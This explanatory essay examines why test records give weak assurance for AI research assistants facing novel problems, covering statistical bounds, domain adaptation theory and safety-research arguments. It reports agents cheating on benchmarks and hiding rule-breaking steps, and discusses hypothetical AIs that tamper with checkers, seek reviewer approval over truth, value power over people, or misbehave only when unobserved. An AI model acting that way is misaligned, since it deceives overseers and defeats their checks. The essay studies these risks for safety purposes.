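# Novel research problems as a distribution shift for AI research assistants

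## The argument: research asks questions that no test contained

Some AI research assistants answer one question at a time, while others are agents that plan experiments, write and run the code, and report the results with little human help. People trust these systems mostly because they did well on tests. Some AI safety researchers think this trust is least justified in frontier research, where people most want the assistants' help, because no test could have contained the questions that come up there. In machine learning, a distribution shift occurs when a system receives different kinds of input in use than it did in testing. A novel research problem looks like an extreme case.

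Suppose a laboratory has an AI assistant that has correctly answered thousands of test questions about machine learning. The laboratory is about to train a model more capable than any it has built, and it has a new training method meant to stop models from lying. A researcher asks the assistant whether the method will keep the stronger model honest. Nobody knows, because the stronger model does not exist yet, so no test could have included this question with its correct answer. The assistant says the method will work and gives reasons, and the laboratory has to decide how much the assistant's test record should count.

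Similar work is already under way. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods against ten known faults of language models, including deception. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, received a score on several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The method against deception was developed on a model with about two billion parameters and still worked on one 4.5 times larger. But the researchers already had all the models in these tests and could measure them, while the laboratory's question concerns a model that nobody has.

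The assistant's answer could be wrong because it can't predict how a training method will act on a stronger model. That would be a failure of skill, which is the ability to solve the problem. Or the assistant could have noticed that its evidence was thin and given a confident yes anyway. That would be a failure of conduct, which is whether it reports honestly and pursues the goal its users intended. The agents in the experiment were highly skilled. Their methods beat the best ideas of experienced human researchers on all seven faults for which the humans had submitted ideas, although the humans had no chance to revise theirs. The agents' conduct was mostly good, but Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and some concealed a step that broke the rules.

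The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes nearly the same distinction, between what models can do (capabilities) and how they tend to behave (propensities), and rates current tests as unreliable for both. The distinction matters here because novelty may affect capabilities and propensities differently. An assistant that lacks the skill for a new problem does little harm if it says so.

### What a test record supports

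A test is a sample from a population of possible questions, called the test distribution. The inputs that a system receives in use come from the deployment distribution. A distribution shift is any difference between the test (or training) distribution and the deployment distribution. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, and an input is out of distribution if the test or training distribution would rarely or never produce it.

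A question can be unseen without being out of distribution. A pupil who correctly adds 200 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers on a test will probably add the other pairs correctly too, because they come from the same population. But those 200 sums are little help in predicting whether the pupil can prove that there are infinitely many primes. The argument about research therefore depends on research questions differing in kind from the test questions, not just being new, and much of the dispute is about how often they do.

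Behavioural assurance is confidence in a system based on its observed outputs in tests rather than on its design or inner workings. According to *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), testing can reveal defects but cannot prove their absence; formal verification can provide that proof for traditional systems, but not for AI systems, whose internal structure engineers cannot meaningfully analyse. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governance frameworks now call for evidence from developers that a system has no hidden objectives, while the usual evaluation methods cover only the outputs that an evaluator can observe.

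Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives three requirements for a language model's safety test results to support a claim about its behavior in use. The test needs enough items to separate a real difference from noise. The items must represent what the system will meet in deployment. A pass must also reflect some general property of the system, not just that it has learned to pass. A longer test helps with noise, within calculable statistical bounds, but it does not make the test representative if the questions that matter cannot be included. Even a small shift can cause failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to bypass a model's safety training.

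### Two norms of design

People can accept all of this and still disagree about what to do, because they have different ideas of when a system is fit for use.

One of these ideas, the security mindset, comes from computer security. Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, writes that security professionals think about how to make things fail, whereas engineers think about how to make them work. His example is a toy ant farm that came without ants. The buyer filled in a card with an address, and the company mailed the ants there. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that anyone could get ants in the mail, but Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to any address.

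Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the idea in MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). A merely paranoid programmer imagines a thief reading the password file and therefore hides the file, then encrypts it, then hides the key. Each measure guards against an attack that somebody happened to think of. A better programmer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the system can check but cannot turn back into the password. A thief who reads the file still cannot log in. This is better reasoning because the case for the system's security no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file. Yudkowsky thinks security rests on a story about why the system is safe, and he wants that story to need as few assumptions as possible.

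The dialogue also considers a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows roughly 10^2,400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, random testing at a billion inputs per second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might. Yudkowsky's concern is any process that selects for the system's unusual states, whether or not an attacker is involved. A research assistant can itself run such a process, because it searches through many possible plans and keeps those that score well. If some plan earns a high score by cheating, a good search is more likely than a random test to find it.

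Under the security mindset, a system counts as unsafe until somebody has an argument that covers the cases nobody tested, and a clean record on benchmarks is not such an argument. Yudkowsky's example is an AI system that might improve itself overnight. The designers should build it to stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check, so that it is safe however fast it can improve and they don't need to guess the speed. He also prefers a list of methods the operators have approved to a list of those they have forbidden. For a research tool, this would mean that an unfamiliar kind of experiment waits until a person approves it, which is safer but slows research.

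Machine learning developed with a different norm, empirical practice, in which developers build a system, measure what it does, fix what fails, and widen its use step by step. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes this approach. The company once expected powerful AI to arrive in a single jump. On that view, it made sense to treat early systems with a caution out of proportion to their power, as OpenAI did when it held back the language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, with each made safe by learning from the one before. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports one full cycle of this process. Internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, and the company paused access, built new tests and safeguards from those failures, and then restored limited access.

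Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, applies the same norm to research assistants in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He expects the automated alignment researcher to come out of many small improvements to existing models, so that safeguards can develop along with it. As evidence that simple remedies have worked, he reports that Anthropic added a modest amount of training data aimed at misbehaviour by agents, and the measured rate fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. He cautions that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) estimates that more capable models have also been better behaved on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

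In empirical practice, a research tool needs a good record so far and a way to notice and repair the next failure. This standard is reasonable if failures are visible and survivable. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks they are, and says developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK". Yudkowsky thinks that at some point a failure will not be survivable. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he grants that human science could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but objects that with powerful AI there will be a first critical try. Most research errors are survivable. If an assistant recommends a bad learning rate, the training run goes badly and somebody changes the rate. A wrong yes to the laboratory's question about honesty is more worrying, because it could lead the laboratory to build and rely on a model that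 deceives it.

### The argument in four steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is short.

1. Confidence in a research assistant comes mainly from tests.
2. Tests consist of questions whose answers somebody already knows, because somebody has to mark them.
3. Research is most valuable where the questions are new.
4. Therefore confidence in the assistant is weakest where the assistant matters most.

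Premise 1 is true of current practice, although developers also watch their systems in use and have begun to study their internals. Premise 2 describes tests of skill well, but it is less accurate for tests of conduct. Chen and colleagues ran audits in which a program plays out adversarial scenarios with the model over several turns and a judge grades the model's behaviour, with no fixed list of right answers. Developers also give models impossible coding tasks and count how often the models cheat. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites results of this kind. So an examiner can test honesty on a problem that has no solution, but the examiner knows it has none, whereas in the laboratory's case no one can tell an honest yes from a dishonest one.

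One objection to premise 3 is that most of the labour in research is routine. According to Leike, Claude already writes almost all of the research code on Anthropic's alignment team and reads most of the transcripts, and decisions that call for research taste take up only a small fraction of the team's time. An assistant could therefore be very useful while doing only familiar work. Barnett and Gillen (2024) offer an answer in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*. They point out that a complex project has many bottlenecks, and when an AI system removes one, the next one limits progress. An assistant that handles only routine steps will therefore speed up research only up to a point. Both observations can be right, and whether the argument applies to a given assistant depends on how much of the new and difficult part of the work people hand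 over to it.

The conclusion also concerns confidence in the assistant, which is different from confidence in its answer. If a proof-checking program accepts an assistant's proof, the proof is correct no matter how the assistant did on its tests. The argument is strongest for what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

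Finally, the conclusion follows from the premises only if good behaviour on known questions does not fully generalise to new ones. Barnett and Gillen give reasons to think it does not.

### Barnett and Gillen's case from novelty

Barnett and Gillen wrote their report at MIRI, though they present its views as their own. It is the fullest statement of the argument, and it is about a particular kind of system: one that can carry out or greatly accelerate scientific projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer, the equivalent of years of human work. They say explicitly that AI systems can be both useful and safe on easier tasks, such as writing fairly simple code. (An appendix considers a more modest assistant that does about four hours of work at a time.)

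The argument starts from the obstacles that arise in a novel research project, which are unpredictable and often unlike earlier ones. A programmer may have to invent a data structure for one problem's peculiar constraints. A scientist may have to sort through a messy debate about which data are real before deciding what experiment to run. A researcher who lacks some skill must acquire it or find a way to do without it. Nobody can list these obstacles beforehand, so nobody can write down the steps for overcoming them, and the only short description of success is the outcome. A system that succeeds anyway must be working out its strategies as it goes, by looking for actions that lead to the outcome.

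That is what Barnett and Gillen mean by saying that such a system pursues a goal, and they give a definition. Let a stand for the system's early actions, s for a stretch of later states of the world, and g for whether the system achieved its goal. The goal is about outcomes if

I(a; g | s) ≤ ε,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable tells about another, and ε is a small number. In words: once an observer knows how the world turned out, learning which actions led there adds almost nothing to the observer's knowledge of whether the system got what it was after. "Cure this patient" is roughly such a goal. "Never deceive the patient" is not, because whether the system obeyed depends on what it did along the way. Barnett and Gillen call rules of this other sort constraints, and they expect a powerful system to have some of each.

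Barnett and Gillen next argue that the system has to learn while it works. It will need some facts that nobody has discovered yet, as well as new skills. For example, physicists on the Manhattan Project invented Monte Carlo methods, which estimate difficult integrals by random sampling, for calculations they could not otherwise do. No earlier training could have included the technique. People could in principle decide what the system learns and when, but they would need to understand both the problem and the gaps in the system's knowledge. In a field that is new to everyone, this would limit the work to human speed, so Barnett and Gillen expect the system to direct its own learning.

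In the simple picture of distribution shift, the system stays fixed and its inputs change. Here the system changes too, so the system doing the research is no longer quite the one that passed the tests. One of their examples shows how this could worsen its conduct. Developers train a system to solve puzzles and penalise it whenever it tampers with the program that checks its solutions. They hope this teaches it not to cheat, but it might instead teach it a false belief, such as that tampering never works. The system would behave the same on every test either way. Later, during its research, it learns more about computers, corrects the belief, and starts to tamper.

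This part of the argument applies only partly to current assistants. Chen and colleagues' agents started each attempt in a fresh session and carried their experience forward in a memory file, but the underlying model did not change. The memory file can change what an agent does, but people can at least read it.

Finally, to recognise a good plan, the system must hold some representation of the outcome it is after. Training shapes this representation only through the plans and actions that earned a reward or a penalty. A system working on a novel problem considers plans very unlike those. Barnett and Gillen say that the training data do not determine how the goal applies to such plans, so developers have to rely on generalisation. They imagine an AI system that learns to run a factory. Influence over the employees helps it run the factory well, so it may come to value power over people partly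 for its own sake. Nothing in its training would reveal this, because the difference would show only if the system had an opportunity to gain far more power than a factory manager ever has.

A research assistant could also go wrong without scheming. Suppose that its training rewarded reports that expert reviewers approved of. An assistant that aims for approval would write the same report as one that aims for truth wherever reviewers can spot an error, which covers nearly everything on a test. Their reports would diverge on questions that reviewers cannot judge, such as the laboratory's question about the stronger model. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats this as a separate problem in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He argues that even for systems that do not fake good behaviour, developers must ensure that their motivations generalise safely to out-of-distribution inputs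 on the first try that matters for safety.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The argument can support either the weak claim that a test record provides less assurance on new problems than on familiar ones, or the strong claim that it provides almost no assurance on new ones.

The weak claim is hard to deny. When the questions in use differ from those on the test, the inference from test results to performance in use can fail in one more way. Kaur's requirement that test items represent deployment is standard for any study that reasons from a sample to a population. The claim is still compatible with a great deal of trust. A surgeon with a long record of success deserves a little less confidence on an unusual case than on a routine one, but most patients would still choose that surgeon.

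The strong claim needs a reason to think that success on the test is very little evidence about the new cases. Barnett and Gillen reject this for skill. They write that a system that has overcome a hundred obstacles can probably overcome another in roughly the same reference class, meaning the same broad family of problems, and their whole case assumes a system whose skill carries over well enough to do novel science. They did think that the language models of early 2024 often broke down on novel obstacles, but their argument doesn't depend on this. They do make something close to the strong claim about conduct. Many different goals fit the same good behaviour in training, only a few of them match the intended one, and they think training on behaviour is "exceedingly unlikely" to single it out.

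This asymmetry is the most interesting part of their position and the most open to challenge. If skill carries over from a hundred familiar obstacles to the next one, one might expect honesty to carry over from a hundred familiar reports. Their implicit answer is that a research project corrects failures of skill, because a plan that doesn't work doesn't produce the outcome, but need not correct a goal that is slightly off. That is plausible, but counting the goals that fit the data does not settle which of them a training process will produce. The same is true of skill. Countless rules fit a pupil's 200 correct sums and give different answers to the next one, yet pupils tend to learn addition. Barnett and Gillen allow that some goals come more naturally to a training process than others, and that the amount and variety of training matter. Garriga-Alonso, in the interview with Transformer,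 argues that language models start with an advantage because they already understand human values fairly well from their initial training on human text. A model can understand a value without acting on it, so this weakens the strong claim about conduct without refuting it, and how far conduct carries over remains an empirical question.

Those who dispute the strong claim give three replies. First, experiments on generalisation can measure how much of a system's skill and honesty carries over from familiar problems to unfamiliar ones. Second, held-out evaluations can use research published after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, so that the questions are new to the model but the examiners know the answers. Third, developers can deploy an assistant incrementally, extending its tasks and autonomy in small steps and correcting it after each, so that it never moves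 very far from work people have already seen it do.

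## What test results can guarantee in theory

If the questions an assistant gets in use come from the same population as its test questions, statisticians can calculate what an error-free test record guarantees. Learning theorists have worked out how much of that guarantee still holds when the two populations differ.

### Clean tests without a shift

Suppose a research assistant answers n test questions and an examiner who never makes mistakes finds no failure. The questions are independent draws from the test distribution, and the assistant will meet the same distribution in use. Let p be the probability that the assistant fails on a random question. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck, so the record is evidence against large values of p. By convention, statisticians reject any value that would have given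 the record less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value they keep solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, as derived in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (2010). After 3,000 tests without a failure, the examiner can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent.

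Drug developers use the same rule. If none of the n patients in a trial has a certain side effect, they take 3/n as the upper limit on its risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces this practice in the medical literature back to 1975.

Language models can repeat narrow tasks many thousands of times without a mistake. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that two small models from 2025, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, made no mistakes in 100,000 runs on several question templates when each answer was the majority vote of eight attempts. The rule of three puts their failure rate on those templates below 0.003 per cent. Establishing "five nines", or 99.999 per cent reliability, would take about 300,000 runs without a mistake.

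Some guarantees are impractical to establish by testing, even without a distribution shift. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about ten billion hours, so testers would expect to run one copy for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, before seeing a failure. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten this enough. In one program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest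 claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

High reliability may be easier to establish for a research assistant than for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testers can establish very high reliability for a system that receives few inputs in use but runs quickly in tests. Suppose a laboratory will ask its assistant 100 critical questions and accepts a 1 per cent chance of one or more wrong answers. The failure rate must then be about one in 10,000, which takes 30,000 tests without a failure to establish. That is feasible if a program can mark the answers, but for research it is harder to get the right questions into the test.

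The laboratory could test less by asking two different assistants if it knew that their failures were independent. If each failed on one question in 1,000, both would then fail together on one question in a million. But Butler and Finelli argue that engineers have no good grounds for assuming that separately written programs fail independently. Without that assumption, confirming the one-in-a-million figure would take three million tests with no joint failures.

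The rule of three also requires a record with no failures, which few agents have. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) covers the more common case, in which developers see some failures and fix them or plan for them. Developers then need to know the chance that the next session contains a kind of failure nobody has seen. The paper's method calculates an upper bound on this chance, and the bound stays valid however often they check it. The method was tested on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure. It took about 3,000 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10 per cent. With no failures at all, the rule of three would have needed 30.

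Their guarantee holds because the sessions come from one fixed distribution, so the chance of a new kind of failure can only fall as testing goes on. Li and colleagues point out that past trials would carry no information about future ones if the probability of failure could change arbitrarily from one trial to the next. Real systems fall between these two cases. Barnett and Gillen expect an assistant to keep learning during a project, which would put it further from the fixed case than a model whose weights never change.

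### What a shift does to the guarantee

Take the assistant with 3,000 clean tests, and suppose that 5 per cent of the questions it meets in use lie outside the support of the test distribution. The other 95 per cent come from the test distribution itself. No test could have revealed a failure on the 5 per cent, so a guarantee has to allow for the assistant getting all of them wrong. The bound on its failure rate becomes

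0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%.

More tests of the same kind barely help. After three million clean tests, the bound is still just over 5 per cent.

The general principle uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of inputs. If the correct answers stay the same,

failure rate in use ≤ failure rate on the test + total variation distance.

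This holds because the inputs on which the assistant fails form a set, and the probability of any set of inputs can be higher in use than in testing by at most that distance. In the example, the distance is 0.05.

Now suppose instead that every question in use could also have appeared on the test, but that some questions are up to 20 times commoner in use. The density ratio r(x) of a question x is its probability in use divided by its probability on the test. Let ℓ(x) be 1 if the assistant fails on x and 0 otherwise. Then

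failure rate in use = average over the test distribution of r(x) × ℓ(x).

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses a more general form of this identity. If r(x) never exceeds 20, the failure rate in use is at most 2 per cent, which is 20 times the rate on the test. It reaches that limit when all the assistant's failures are on questions that became 20 times more common.

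In the drug example, if only 300 of the 3,000 trial patients were over 75, the rule of three gives a limit of 3/300, or 1 per cent, for people over 75. That is ten times the limit for the whole trial, because people over 75 made up a tenth of it. If doctors prescribe the drug only to people over 75, the 1 per cent limit is the relevant one.

Each bound can be useless where the other works. For questions outside the support, the density ratio is infinite, so the second bound guarantees nothing. If questions that made up 5 per cent of the test make up everything in use, the total variation distance is 0.95, so the first bound guarantees almost nothing, but the density ratio still guarantees 2 per cent. More tests can make up for a shift only if the test covers every question that comes up in use. In this example, 60,000 clean tests would bring the 2 per cent back down to 0.1 per cent. The laboratory's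 question about a model that does not exist yet had no chance of appearing on the test with its answer, so it belongs with the 5 per cent that the test doesn't cover.

Li and colleagues extend their method to correct for the density ratio, provided it is known and bounded, by giving more weight to failures on questions that the test undersampled. An examiner can meet this condition by deliberately oversampling certain tasks from a known population. Usually the true ratio is unknown, and *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) cites evidence that corrections based on an estimated ratio can be fragile even under seemingly minor shifts. Estimating the ratio also requires a sample of the inputs in use, and no such sample exists for next year's research questions.

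Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how far wrong an examiner can go. One example is a self-driving car that met little snow in testing and now belongs to someone who lives in a snowy region. Let ε be the share of dangerous inputs on the test, δ their share in use, L the extra loss that an unsafe system suffers on them, and m the number of tests. Compare a safe system with an unsafe one that behaves identically on all other inputs. Whatever method the examiner uses to estimate the risk in use from randomly drawn tests, the average error over the two systems is at least

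(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

If one test question in 30,000 is dangerous, but half the questions in real use are, and the unsafe system always fails on dangerous questions, then 3,000 tests leave an average error of at least 11 percentage points in the estimated failure rate. A model might also recognise tests and misbehave only when it sees no sign of one. In that case ε, the share of test questions that are dangerous, is zero, and running more tests won't expose the misbehaviour.

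### The domain-adaptation bound

Nobody can estimate the total variation distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It also measures shift too broadly, because it counts every difference between two populations, including those that don't affect the answers. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) replaces it with a distance that counts only the differences that matter to a given family of rules. In one of the paper's examples, a spam filter learns from one group's email and is then used on a new user's email. The original population is the source and the new one is the target.

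Let H be the set of rules that training could produce, where each rule answers yes or no to any input. For every rule h in H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The source error is how often h is wrong on the source population. This is the part that ordinary testing estimates.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the two populations differ, based on how often rules in H disagree with each other. Any two rules disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between these fractions for any pair. Measuring it requires inputs from both populations but no answers. A practical approximation is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier does badly, the divergence is probably small.

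The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves. If the source error is 1 per cent, half the divergence is 4 percentage points and λ is 2 per cent, the target error is at most 7 per cent. If no rule in H does well on both populations, λ is large, and a low source error is no longer a reason to expect a low target error.

Calculating λ requires the correct answers to target inputs, because it depends on how often the rules are wrong on those inputs. The new email user can label some messages, but the laboratory has no answers to collect. Researchers therefore have to assume that λ is small, based on what they know about the subject. Ben-David and colleagues have good grounds for this assumption in language processing, because properties such as parts of speech are largely stable from one kind of text to another.

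The rule "give the correct answer" makes no errors on old or new questions, because the truth is the same for both, so λ is zero if H contains this rule. If H contains every possible rule, λ is therefore zero, but some pair of rules disagrees on exactly the inputs that the test left out, and half the divergence grows to the full total variation distance. The result is the earlier bound, with its 5.1 per cent. A smaller H can make the divergence smaller, but using it requires an argument that one of the remaining rules can handle the new questions.

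The divergence term also makes the concern about approval-seeking precise. Suppose training could produce either an honest rule or one that writes whatever reviewers will approve, and that their reports differ on 0.1 per cent of test questions and 30 per cent of research questions. Half the divergence is then at least 29.9 percentage points. λ may still be close to zero, because the honest rule does well on both populations. But the tests barely distinguish the two rules, so a good test score is weak evidence about which one training produced.

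The bound is not much use for calculating actual numbers for a modern assistant. The full version also includes a term for the error in estimating the divergence from samples. This term grows with the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules in H can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 100, far smaller than any language model's, and 3,000 unlabelled questions from each population, the term adds about 300 percentage points to the bound. Reducing that to 10 points takes about five million questions from each population. The bound is more useful for showing what a guarantee has to assume.

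### Impossibility results

A cleverer learning method cannot avoid these assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that neither a small divergence nor a small λ is enough on its own. This holds however many source examples with answers and target examples without answers the learner has. It also holds under covariate shift, which means that the inputs may change but the correct answer to each input does not. When only one of the two quantities is required to be small, it is possible to construct populations such that, for any learner, some assignment of answers makes it wrong on at least half of the target inputs with a probability of at least one half.

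Their simplest example uses closely spaced points along a line. The source is the odd-numbered points, where the answer is always no, and the target is the even-numbered points, where it is always yes. The available rules answer yes below some cut-off and no above it. Because the odd and even points alternate, any two such rules disagree on about the same fraction of each population, so the divergence is almost zero. Yet the rule that is perfect on the source is wrong on nearly all of the target. A learner could not detect this, because its data would be exactly the same if the answer at every even-numbered point were no.

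Covariate shift holds trivially in this example because no point occurs in both populations, so no point can have two different answers. The same is true of research questions that nobody has asked before. Knowing that the correct answers don't change therefore gives little assurance that test results will carry over to new questions.

Weighting the source examples to resemble the target, which applies the density-ratio idea to training, is also risky. The same paper describes two tasks that look identical in their training data. Reweighting cuts the target error from 100 per cent to nearly zero on one task, but raises it from zero to nearly 100 per cent on the other.

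These worst-case results show that every method fails in some possible world, but not how common such worlds are. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues say that adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and humans as well as machines. Their theorems no longer apply once the learner has some answers from the target population. This matters in research because a laboratory can often run a few experiments of the new kind before relying on the assistant for the rest. The theorems do rule out a guarantee based only on source answers and the assumption that the truth stays the same.

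### Novelty and extrapolation

Failure on new problems may not be inherent in using a learned system for research. If it were, newness alone should predict failure, and there is a well-known geometrical reason to doubt that it does.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) tests the common claim that learning systems interpolate well and extrapolate badly. It uses a standard definition, under which a system interpolates if the new input lies within the convex hull of its training data and extrapolates otherwise. For points in a plane, the convex hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them, and the idea extends to any number of dimensions.

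In high dimensions, new points rarely fall inside the hull. For points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside only if there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d earlier points. With 100 dimensions, that is about ten trillion. A tiny colour photograph from CIFAR, a standard image collection, has 3,072 dimensions. The same pattern appears in the internal features of a trained network. Using randomly chosen features of ImageNet photographs, Balestriero and colleagues found that the share of test images inside the hull fell from 90 per cent with 10 features to 26 per cent with 20 and 1 per cent with 30. Image classifiers still do very well on such test images, so on this definition they extrapolate successfully nearly all the time.

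*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) argues in response that images only appear to be so high-dimensional. Most arrangements of pixels look like noise, and real images occupy a much lower-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all arrangements. Balestriero and colleagues had already considered this and found that, even when the data lay on a one-dimensional curve, the number of points needed to keep new ones inside the hull grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve wound through. Both observations can be correct, because the convex hull is a poor measure of familiarity. A new photograph of a cat may lie outside the hull and still be close to other photographs of cats, which is probably why the classifier recognises it.

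The fact that a question is new does not show that an assistant will get it wrong. A new lemma may match nothing in the training data and still be provable with a standard technique. Anyone who predicts failure has to explain how the new question differs from the old ones and why the difference matters. But the guarantee from test results does not cover a new question unless someone can justify an assumption that connects it to the old ones. Under the security mindset, the lack of a guarantee may be reason enough to withhold trust, even without evidence that the assistant will fail.

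### New inputs and changed rules

A shift is more serious when the relation between questions and answers changes too. Covariate shift is a change in which inputs occur, as when a spam filter's user starts getting email about a new hobby. Posterior drift is a change in the rule that assigns answers to inputs, as when a new user wants the newsletters that earlier users marked as spam. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024), a set of university slides, gives an error bound with a separate term for each. The term for posterior drift is proportional to the average difference between the old rule and the new one.

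Strictly speaking, research mostly brings new inputs governed by old rules. Next year's proofs will be valid by the same logic as this year's, and a new experiment doesn't change the laws of physics. But what a scientist or a model has learned is often a regularity that held in every case so far and can fail in new ones. For centuries, physicists combined velocities by simple addition, and this worked at every speed they could measure. It fails near the speed of light, even though the laws of physics are the same there.

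Suppose the laboratory's training method has kept every model honest so far, but would fail on a model capable enough to hide its lies from the people who grade it. If the description of each case includes the model's capability, a single unchanging rule covers all of them. But every case in the record involves a weaker model, so the record cannot show how the answer depends on capability. For anyone relying on the record, the effect is the same as a changed rule. Chen and colleagues tested one such relationship over a short range by trying their anti-deception method on a model 4.5 times larger. Their result is useful evidence about models slightly beyond that range, and weaker evidence about much stronger ones.

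For conduct, the intended rule doesn't change. An honest report says what the evidence supports, whether the problem is new or old. But the assistant may have learned some other rule that agreed with honesty on the training examples. Benjamin Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop. When the robot is put to use, a vase is in the way. Breaking it could be good, bad or neutral, and all three are consistent with the robot's training. Plaut concludes that some shifts create an ambiguity that the training data cannot resolve, however well a system generalises.

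This is a good argument that the problem is inherent for a robot that has seen only coffee-making. It is weaker for a language model, which has read a lot about vases and how people feel when one breaks. Plaut notes that a situation may be unfamiliar relative to a model's later training but familiar relative to its initial training on text. The remaining ambiguity depends on everything the model has learned, and it is hard to work out from theory how much remains about honesty in unfamiliar research.

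### Recognising unfamiliar questions and asking for help

The limits above apply to what an examiner can certify in advance from a system's behaviour. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind and states that it doesn't cover methods that read a model's internal structure, or detectors that monitor inputs once the system is in use. An assistant might therefore be safe on questions that no test covered, if it recognises them as unfamiliar and stops.

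Plaut's agenda develops this idea. Plaut considers distribution shift inevitable, because the world changes and no training can cover everything, and constant human supervision too slow and expensive. Plaut instead proposes that the agent notice when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation and then ask a mentor, a person or system that can show it what to do.

Asking for help also deals with a problem that trial and error can't solve. An agent facing two unmarked doors, one leading to permanent reward and the other to permanent failure, can't learn which is which by trying them, because one wrong choice is final. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that, with a mentor, there is an algorithm that works even when mistakes are irreversible. Its total shortfall compared with the mentor and the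 number of times it asks for help both grow more slowly than time, so in the long run the agent does nearly as well as the mentor and rarely needs help.

The proof assumes local generalisation, meaning that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar situations, less reliably as the similarity decreases. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that without this assumption, an agent that rarely asks for help can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe. The proof also requires that the algorithm measure the similarity between situations perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic, and that the set of possible policies not be too complex.

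Local generalisation is doubtful in parts of research. The equation x² + y² = z² has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, while x³ + y³ = z³ has none, although the only change is from 2 to 3 in the exponents. Plaut answers this sort of problem by saying that similarity needs a suitable encoding. If the risk of cancer rises sharply for spots above 3 millimetres on an X-ray, a suitable encoding will treat spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres as dissimilar. Experts in a mature field may know which small differences matter, but research at the frontier is often done to find that out.

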